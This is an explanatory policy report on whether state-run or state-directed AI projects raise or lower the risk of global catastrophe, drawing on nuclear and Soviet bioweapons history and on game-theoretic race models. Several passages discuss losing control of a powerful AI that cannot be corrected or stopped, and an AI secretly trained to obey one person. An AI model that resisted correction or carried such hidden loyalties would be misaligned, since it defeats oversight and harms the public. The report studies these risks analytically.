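# Do National AI Projects Raise or Lower the Risk of Global Catastrophe?

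## What a national AI project is and how it could change the risk

In a national AI project, a state runs, owns, or funds and directs a programme to build advanced artificial intelligence. Private companies do most of this work today, nearly all of it in the United States and China. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was updated in August 2026 and puts 90% of the computing power for frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) in those two countries. Other governments worry about depending on the two countries, and the two worry about each other. Both worries have led to plans for state programmes. People who study the dangers of AI disagree about whether such programmes make a global catastrophe more or less likely.

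Much of the dispute concerns AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence far exceeds people at these tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that expected timelines have since shortened so quickly that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it is already here.

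### Four kinds of project

In a state-run frontier programme, a government itself tries to build the world's most capable AI. In 2024, for example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

A government can also leave the labs in private hands and direct what they do. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how the US government used export controls in June 2026 to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. This is a borderline case under the definition, because the government gave the orders without owning the company or paying for the model.

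Several states can share a frontier AI project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes one and cites the particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Leicht has sketched another that would cost about $500 billion.

National models behind the frontier are far more common. A country builds one for its own languages, agencies and industries, without trying to match the best in the world. Switzerland trained one such model, Apertus, from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), it translates them better than Llama Scout, from the American company Meta. The same analysis finds that all these national models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer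 than 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

Governments usually call their projects "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build or run without another country's permission. The two ideas only partly overlap. CNAS counts 184 sovereign AI projects, but 59% of them concern infrastructure such as data centres and only 32% concern models. Most also rely on foreign suppliers, and the American chip designer NVIDIA supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects. A country can therefore have a national AI project without having sovereign AI. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a June 2026 workshop, reports that debates about sovereignty focus mainly on dependence and market concentration, and that many governments see large-scale AI risks as remote.

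How a national AI project could change the risk depends heavily on the kind of project. South Korea's A.X K1, a government-backed model with 519 billion parameters, is free for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal it. A secret American programme to build superintelligence would give rivals a reason to steal its work and perhaps to bomb its facilities.

### Five routes to a different risk

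In this report, a global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, up to and including extinction. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) uses a similar threshold when it describes its work on events that could "permanently cripple or destroy humanity", including nuclear war and pandemics. A stock market crash would not qualify, nor would a dictatorship that people can later overthrow, but a permanent worldwide dictatorship would.

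*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), names four kinds of AI catastrophe. People could lose control of a powerful AI system and be unable to correct or stop it. Terrorists or reckless users could use AI to make biological weapons. Great powers could go to war over AI. A regime could use AI to lock in its rule permanently. A national project could change the odds of all four in five ways.

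One is the speed of the race, in which each developer hurries, and may cut safety work, for fear that another will finish first. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, observes that merging the Western labs might prompt China to merge and speed up its own. The danger is larger if China is not yet racing, and Rendall and colleagues think it does not appear bent on superintelligence so far. But a merger would also end the competition among the domestic labs. Pooling their chips could lengthen the country's lead over foreign rivals and let it go slowly later, when caution matters most. However, the country might not use its lead that way. Forethought suspects that a government that had set up a project to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

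The effort that goes into safety depends partly on that hurry, but a project can also change it directly. A single authority can impose safeguards on all the work at once, and it has no customers to lose by waiting. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers a scenario of direct US government control, proposes that the project continuously check whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than people. But a monopoly loses the benefits of competition. Rival companies scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, and they have some reason to build safer products if buyers can tell the difference. Nobody knows whether these pressures outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

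A national project could also change the risk that someone steals model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A national project can bring government-grade security and leave spies with fewer places to break into, but it also makes the most valuable target obvious. Forethought expects a merged project to draw earlier and more serious attacks, and points out that a big enough project could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than the separate labs combined. The effects probably differ by attacker. Better security would keep out a terrorist group, but China is among the most capable attackers and would have a stronger motive than before. A merger may therefore do more to stop weapons-grade AI from spreading to small groups than to stop China from catching up.

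Power concentration means that a small group gains power that nobody else can check, up to a coup or a permanent dictatorship. A state project can raise this risk by removing rival labs whose engineers might notice problems, such as an AI that its makers have secretly trained to obey one person. It also ties the country's most powerful technology closely to the head of government. It could lower the risk if the alternative is a company whose executives answer to hardly anyone, or if several countries share control and watch each other. Rules can also help, such as one that lets many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. Forethought worries that a government can repeal such rules more easily than it can get rid of a competitor.

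The last route is war between states. If a rival government believes that a project will leave it defenceless, it has a reason to attack the data centres before the work is done. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think such an attack might well be limited to cyber or conventional weapons, and that this could make it more tempting. Rendall and colleagues add that governments could misjudge their chances. AI capability can't be counted by satellite as missiles can, so two governments might each believe that they would win. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, disputes that a project would leave rivals defenceless. He argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, though a government that wrongly feared a first strike might still shoot early. A project could also make war less likely. AGI might help to monitor arms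 control agreements or reduce the misperceptions that start wars. And a government that controls its country's frontier AI can promise another government that it will stop development, which is hard to do on behalf of private companies.

Reducing one of these risks can increase another. Secrecy protects the weights, but it also leaves rivals unsure how far along the project is, and it keeps out the public and the legislators who might check the people in charge. Estimating the net effect requires knowing roughly how large each danger is to begin with, and experts disagree widely about that. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. The Forethought researchers put the chance of doom from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which is one reason they give more weight to the risk of dictatorship.

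### Compared with what?

Whether a national AI project raises the risk depends on the baseline, meaning what would happen without the project. Suppose an invented country has three leading AI companies, and its government is considering merging them into a state laboratory. The figures below are made-up chances, in percent, that each cause leads to a global catastrophe within ten years. For simplicity, at most one of the causes can lead to a catastrophe.

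| Cause | Three companies, no rules | State laboratory | Three companies, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed, unsafe development | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Stolen model weights | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Coup or permanent dictatorship | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| War with a rival | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 4 |

The laboratory cuts the risk from 9% to 6% if the government would otherwise leave the companies alone, but raises it from 4% to 6% if the government would otherwise hold them to the laboratory's safety and security standards. Two officials could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the merger, because only one of them thinks the legislature would pass strict rules.

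The effect of a real proposal also depends on what it is compared with. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares a project shared by several governments, including the American one, with different alternatives. The shared project lowers the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship relative to a US-only government project, because it limits what any one country can do. But it concentrates more power than well-regulated private companies would, which raises the risk of abuse. It also has more people to keep secrets from than a US-only project, because more governments are involved, though government involvement could bring better security than private companies manage.

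The MIRI team's ratings give a similar picture, though on a coarser scale. The team rates an American national project high for loss of control, war and bad lock-in, and low for misuse. It rates the present arrangement, lightly regulated private development, high for loss of control and misuse, and middling for war and lock-in. By these ratings, replacing private development with a national project would lower the risk of misuse but raise the risks of war and lock-in. The team prefers an international halt to frontier development, which it rates middling for lock-in and low for everything else. A national project rates worse than a halt for loss of control, war and lock-in, and the same for misuse. The ratings are the team's own judgements from general descriptions of each future and don't come from a model. The scale also has only three steps, so two futures can both rate "high" for loss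 of control even if one is twice as dangerous as the other.

A baseline also has to account for how others would react. A Chinese crash programme belongs in the baseline if China would start one anyway, but it is an effect of the American project if China would start one only in response. Many disagreements about national projects stem from different judgements about which of these is true.

### Arguments that begin with "if"

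Most arguments for and against national projects have the form "if these premises hold, then this should be done." An argument is valid when its premises, if true, guarantee its conclusion, whether or not they are actually true. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Arguments* (2022) gives the example that all horses are mammals, Sebastian is a horse, and therefore Sebastian is a mammal. Replacing "mammal" with "bird" leaves the argument valid, even though its first premise and conclusion are then false.

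Leicht relies on this distinction in his case for a frontier project among middle powers, countries other than the US and China with enough money, talent or industry to influence AI. "No one contests the logic itself," he writes; critics, and he counts himself among them, dispute the premises. There are roughly four:

1. Frontier AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. Models that trail the frontier by some months are not good enough.
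3. The United States is too unreliable a supplier.
4. Today's method, with its enormous demand for computing power, remains the way to reach the frontier.

Anyone who accepts all four and does not want their country to be at another's mercy can hardly deny that it needs its own frontier project.

Suppose a reader thinks each of the four premises is 80% likely to be true. If the premises are independent, meaning that learning one is true doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

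But independence is a strong assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a theorem that doesn't need it, which states that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Here that sum is four times 20%, or 80%, so the premises guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 20% likely. If the four premises were either all true or all false, the chance that all of them hold would be the full 80%. Leicht's premises are probably a little correlated in this way, because if the frontier gives a decisive advantage, trailing models will also tend to fall short. A careful estimate would start with the probability of the first premise, then take the second assuming the first is true, and so on.

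Even then, the product can vary widely. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied his estimates for six premises and got about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI systems that seek power. Using low-end and high-end estimates instead gave a range of about 1% to about 40%. He also regrouped the argument into three premises, in case the number of steps had biased him, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this proved much, since he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises.

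The probabilities of the premises multiply to 41%, which is the chance that they are all true. The conclusion is at least that likely, because it could also be right for other reasons. For example, a group of countries might do well to build a frontier model to support its industry, even if the United States were a perfectly reliable supplier.

Some advocates of merging the Western labs say that a merger is inevitable, and that if it is, people should start shaping a good one now. Forethought agrees that this would follow if a merger were inevitable, but rejects the claim that it is, partly because governments can get deeply involved in AI through contracts and partnerships without merging the labs.

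Katzke and Futerman offer an internal critique of the case for an American race to superintelligence, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had made that year. They accept its premises and argue that these lead to a different conclusion. The first premise is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a military advantage large enough to defeat any rival, including one with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent then has good reason to attack first. An AI that could overpower any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. And the few people in command of it would hold a power at home that courts and legislatures could hardly restrain.

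The critique applies only to people who hold the assumptions. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear power can set aside both the critique and this particular reason for racing. Those who do hold the assumptions still have to weigh the dangers of a race against the danger of holding back while a rival races. Katzke and Futerman argue that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint to racing and would race only if they believed that others would, so much depends on whether each side can verify what the other is doing.

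## Two earlier state programmes: the atomic bomb and Soviet biological weapons

Between 1942 and 1945, the United States built the first nuclear weapons in the Manhattan Project, with British and Canadian help. The project cost about $2 billion and took up 0.4% of American economic output in its peak year. The Soviet biological weapons programme comes up less often in debates about AI, though it lasted much longer and employed tens of thousands of people. Both governments expanded their secret programmes partly because of a largely mistaken fear that an enemy had one too.

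### The German bomb

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they thought Germany might build an atomic bomb, which could win Hitler the war, and so the Allies had to have one first. The worry was reasonable in 1939, because German chemists had just discovered nuclear fission, and Germany had the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the uranium mines of occupied Czechoslovakia.

By 1942, however, the German army had concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and the work shrank to small reactor experiments. The Allies did not know this, so the US Army sent a mission called Alsos, led scientifically by the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, into Europe behind the advancing troops to find out how far Germany had got. In Strasbourg in November 1944, Goudsmit's team found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a colleague of Heisenberg's, and concluded from them that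 Germany had no bomb and could not build one soon. In April 1945 the mission reached Haigerloch, in south-west Germany, where Heisenberg's group had tried and failed to sustain a chain reaction in its last experimental reactor, housed in a rock cellar.

Work on the American bomb continued, and the first test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, about ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The German threat had always been less important to the government's plans than to the physicists' argument. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project already favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target. In September 1944, two months before the find in Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan.

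Historians usually describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, as the only scientist who resigned for reasons of conscience. In *Rotblat Account*, he writes that he was first shocked in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he stayed on for some months because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up long before, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

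Rotblat later asked why so few others had left. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether the theory was right before they joined any debate about using the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most had no moral scruples about the work. He published this account in 1985, after decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons, so he was hardly neutral about his colleagues' motives. He also reports that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his colleagues never heard the argument for leaving from the one person who had acted on it. In July 1945, seventy scientists signed a petition asking the US to use the bomb only if Japan refused to surrender, but it did not reach President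 Truman before the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### Could a test set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each patch of burning air heated the next one enough, the fire would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, soon found reasons to think this would not happen. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, remembered taking the danger very seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

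Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full calculation in a report in 1946, the year after the Trinity test. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen nuclei would add energy to the air with how fast electrons would lose energy as radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it. The fire could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it. Where the physics was uncertain, they deliberately overestimated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided and that every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that seemed possible.

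Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at a temperature just above 10 million electronvolts, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. That is more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than a fission explosion. Light would also carry energy away from the hot electrons, making a spreading fire even less likely.

The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they also wrote that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable. Bethe sounded more certain in a 1991 interview, quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, in which he recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, reported that Compton would have stopped the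 work if the chance of ignition had come out above about three in a million. Bethe objected that the physicists had never been dealing with a probability, because ignition could not happen.

Even a three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, before counting anyone born later. Such calculations can also be wrong. In 1954, physicists from Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel would stay inert. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The ignition calculation had much more room for error because it used worst-case assumptions throughout. But a handful of people in a secret programme made that judgement for everyone alive, and nobody outside could check it.

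### What espionage did to the American lead

Groves divided the project into compartments so that few people would understand the whole. The secrecy was better at keeping Americans uninformed than at stopping Soviet spies. Harry Truman was vice president for almost three months without being told what the project was for, and got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. The Soviet Union had at least three sources at Los Alamos. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945 and escaped detection until 1949. The security officers did suspect Rotblat. They showed his superior a dossier alleging that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb, but the intelligence chief had to concede that the dossier was worthless.

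The project's secrecy was itself a clue to its existence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, in August 1949, four years after Trinity. A month earlier, the CIA had named mid-1953 as the most probable date. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. By that estimate, the American lead would have lasted five or six years without the spies, instead of four. Even with the stolen designs, Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium.

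Stalin kept the Soviet project small during the war, then ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. Much of the Soviet effort was therefore an effect of the American project, and a baseline that assumes a Soviet crash programme would have happened anyway understates how dangerous the American one was. Even without the American project, some country would very likely have built a bomb within a decade or two, since the physics was public by 1939. The project probably brought nuclear weapons forward by some years.

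The US also did not turn its lead into lasting control. In 1946 it proposed that an international authority take over dangerous nuclear work, but it wanted to keep its own bombs until the system was running. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

### A programme that grew under a ban

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons but does not provide for inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until shortly before he defected in 1992, said it employed about 30,000 people.

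In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had merely hidden their own programme. He changed his mind only when he toured the American sites in December 1991 and found that the weapons work had stopped long before. American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that, around the time of Nixon's decision, the US used double agents to tell the Soviets that a secret American programme was continuing. Nobody knows how much this mattered. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and the officials who ran the programme had budgets and careers to protect, so they had reason to believe in an American threat whatever the evidence.

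On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people in the Urals. At least 66 people died. According to Alibek, who heard the account second-hand, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust duct, and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records.

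The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues established the source of the outbreak in a 1994 study in *Science*. They visited the city in 1992 and 1993, identified 77 patients, and interviewed survivors and the families of the dead to learn where each patient had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran south from the laboratory. Farther along the same line, sheep and cows had died of anthrax in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April but not on other days around that time. Meat from a market would not have sickened people and animals along a straight line. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these indicated that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram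 of spores.

The 1979 anthrax accident at Sverdlovsk was nowhere near a global catastrophe, partly because anthrax rarely passes from person to person. But the Soviet programme also made weapons from smallpox, which does spread between people, at a time when countries were ending routine vaccination because the disease had disappeared. An escape of smallpox could have killed people worldwide. The secrecy that hid the programme from other governments also hid the cause of the accident from the doctors treating its victims, and for 13 years it kept Soviet citizens from holding anyone to account. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief at the time of the accident, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992 as Russian president.

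### Are state-owned facilities less safe?

Both programmes largely regulated themselves and handled some of the world's most dangerous materials, so they cannot show whether state ownership itself makes an operation less safe. American utilities and hospitals offer better evidence, because governments and companies run similar facilities under the same rules.

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, expected public facilities to break more rules than private ones. A company can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public agency has to ask politicians for the money. The agency also has less reason to fear penalties, because a fine takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to serve, and the Environmental Protection Agency can hardly shut down the Navy. A public body can also seek help from allies in the legislature.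 The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court several times over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption from Congress.

To test this, they compared violations of two federal laws by government-owned and other facilities. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities serving at least 10,000 people, 89% of which were government-owned. They adjusted for features of the facilities, such as size, for local income, poverty and unemployment, and for differences between states and years.

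| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
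| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The evidence is stronger for violations than for lenient enforcement, where only the gap in fines is statistically significant. But the gap in violations also becomes statistically insignificant when Konisky and Teodoro include every kind of large air polluter, which they attribute to the variety of facilities in that group. Public and private owners may also face different conditions that the data don't measure. For example, governments often keep hospitals and water systems that no company wants to run.

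Companies have their own reasons to cut corners, and the sale of about half of America's nuclear reactors around 2000 made it possible to test whether they did. Utilities with prices set by state regulators sold the reactors to power producers that operated in competitive markets. Most of the sellers were also private, so the sales provide evidence about market pressure but little evidence about state ownership. In *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, Hausman (2013) studied 103 reactors, comparing changes in safety at those that were sold with changes over the same period at those that were not. She published the work the following year as *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*.

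After a sale, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 17% relative to the other reactors, fires by 46%, and serious enforcement actions by 35%. None of these drops is statistically significant at the 5% level. But the sold reactors also ran more, which gave them more chances to have an accident. Per unit of electricity generated, the drops were 28%, 54% and 42%, and the first and third are significant. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods for the unplanned shutdowns and power changes. They found a much smaller effect, which is no longer significant when data from 2008 and 2009 are excluded. Hausman published a reply. The sales may not have made reactors safer, but neither analysis suggests that they made them more dangerous.

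In a 2014 summary of her research, Hausman attributes the good safety record to the money owners lost during an outage. A running reactor earned large profits, and the regulator could shut down an unsafe one. She warns that the result might not hold under a weaker regulator or at a plant close to retirement. Her data cover ordinary incidents rather than meltdown risk, which nobody can observe directly.

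These studies give only modest support to the view that a state AI laboratory would be less safe than a company. If the 20% gap in serious air violations applied to the hypothetical state laboratory in the previous section, its 2% risk from rushed development would rise to 2.4%, and its total risk would still fall between those of unregulated and strictly regulated companies. An outside regulator with the power to stop the work probably matters more than who owns the laboratory. A government can more easily impose such a regulator on a company than on itself. This is the strongest argument here for private ownership, but it is weak if the government would not regulate the companies.

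### How far the nuclear comparison holds for AI

American officials often invoke the Manhattan Project when they talk about AI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, though she finds one of them useful. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. In both cases, she writes, politicians and the public have worried about leaving so much to one person.

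But she points out that the harm arises differently. A nuclear strike kills people within the hour, on the orders of the person who controls the weapon. A released AI model does harm later, when strangers use it, for example, to attack infrastructure or develop a biological weapon. Governments have never offered nuclear weapons to the public, so the nuclear precedent is little help in deciding when to release a model. A national project that kept its models secret would reduce this danger. It would not solve the problem of one-person control and might well worsen it, since the same president could end up commanding both the nuclear arsenal and the most capable AI. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to authorise a launch, and an AI project could adopt a similar rule.

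The historian Adam Tooze objects that comparing AI to the nuclear arms race is too comforting. People who make the comparison know that the world survived, and in *Against historic normalization* (2026) Tooze suspects that they would make it less readily if the arms race had ended in a nightmare. In *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), a Chinese version of his argument published by Caixin, he adds that AI grew out of private companies and the search and advertising business. Without the Manhattan Project there would have been no American bomb in 1945, whereas American companies will go on building frontier AI whether or not the government starts a project. The question for AI is therefore mostly whether a state would handle the work more safely than these companies do, and there was no private bomb-maker to compare with Los Alamos.

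The experience with spies does apply to AI, where the problem may be worse. Fuchs's information saved the Soviets only a year or two because they still had to make plutonium. A thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model. Chips would still limit how widely the thief could use the model and how quickly they could train a better one, so American export controls on chips have a role somewhat like that of scarce uranium in the 1940s. Vetting staff would help less than one might expect, given that security officers at Los Alamos investigated the wrong physicist.

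Both programmes also suggest that a project can outlast its justification. If the United States started an AI project for fear of a Chinese one and then learned that China was not racing, the money already spent and people's careers would still keep it going, as they did in 1945. Rotblat could only leave quietly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a board that could stop the work and a formal channel for dissent, with a representative to protect the objector's anonymity. Such rules would be most useful if they also required the project's leaders to re-examine their beliefs about the rival at fixed intervals. Alibek's colleagues never had to do that and went on preparing for an American programme that had closed more than twenty years earlier.

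The ignition calculation is harder to repeat for AI. Konopinski and his colleagues could put a limit on the danger because physicists already understood how hot gases gain and lose energy. Researchers have no comparable theory for predicting whether people could control an AI system more capable than themselves. *Safety Features* reports little scientific agreement on how difficult it would be to keep control, and quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. If an AI project's leaders adopted Compton's limit of three in a million, they would have no way to show that they had met it.

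## What mathematical models say about adding or merging projects

There have been too few secret weapons programmes to show how the number of projects affects the danger, so researchers have built mathematical models of races. In these models, each developer decides how careful to be, knowing that more care slows it down. Nobody can measure most of the models' inputs, so the models cannot give the real chance of a catastrophe. They are better at showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk, and which assumptions that result depends on.

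### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winning team's *s* is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

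The number *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score. That rarely changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but could nearly always change it if they range from 0 to 0.1.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

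The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team also takes on extra risk *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

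(*ε*/*μ*) × *s* × *e* = *ε*/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this exceeds 1, the teams take complete precautions. Adding rivals makes every team less careful because a team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins, which happens less often with more rivals.

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. When every team knows every capability, only the gap *Δ* between the top two matters. The runner-up can overtake the leader only if its safety level is lower by more than *Δ*. That stops being worthwhile once the leader lowers its safety to *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if *Δ* is larger than *e*.

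| What each team knows | Safety of the winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) |
| Its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *μn*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if *μ* < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] |
| Every team's capability | *Δ*/*e* | 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if *μ* < *e*; otherwise add (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] |

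Safety cannot exceed 1, and in the first row the chance of disaster cannot fall below 0.

### Two developers compared with three

With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and number of teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, three teams | 67% | 75% | 75% |
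| *e* = 0.5, two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, three teams | 33% | 63% | 53% |

In the top left cell, for example, each of two teams chooses *s* = 1/(1 × 2), so the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team lowers each team's *s* to 1/3 and raises the chance of disaster to 67%.

A third team or more enmity raises the chance of disaster in every case here, but a third team can lower it when capability matters more. If *μ* is 4, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, a third team lowers the chance from 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams take risks in that version, and a weak team is less likely to win against two rivals than against one. If *μ* and enmity stay the same but every team's capability is public, the third team raises the chance from 12% to 17%. Armstrong and colleagues think that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the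 divided teams somehow forgot what they knew about each other.

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows how close its rival is can work out how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. But the teams choose only once, so they can't watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their pace continuously. If they hide their internal capabilities, a slow pace is harder to sustain. The value of information to governments therefore probably depends on whether they have agreed to hold back. Inspectors can help enforce an agreement, but without one, a spy's report that a rival is six months behind may only make the leader speed up.

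### Dividing resources between speed and safety

The economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give each firm a limited stock of resources, such as computing power. Each firm faces a simple constraint:

resources for speed + resources for safety = the firm's total resources

Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI.

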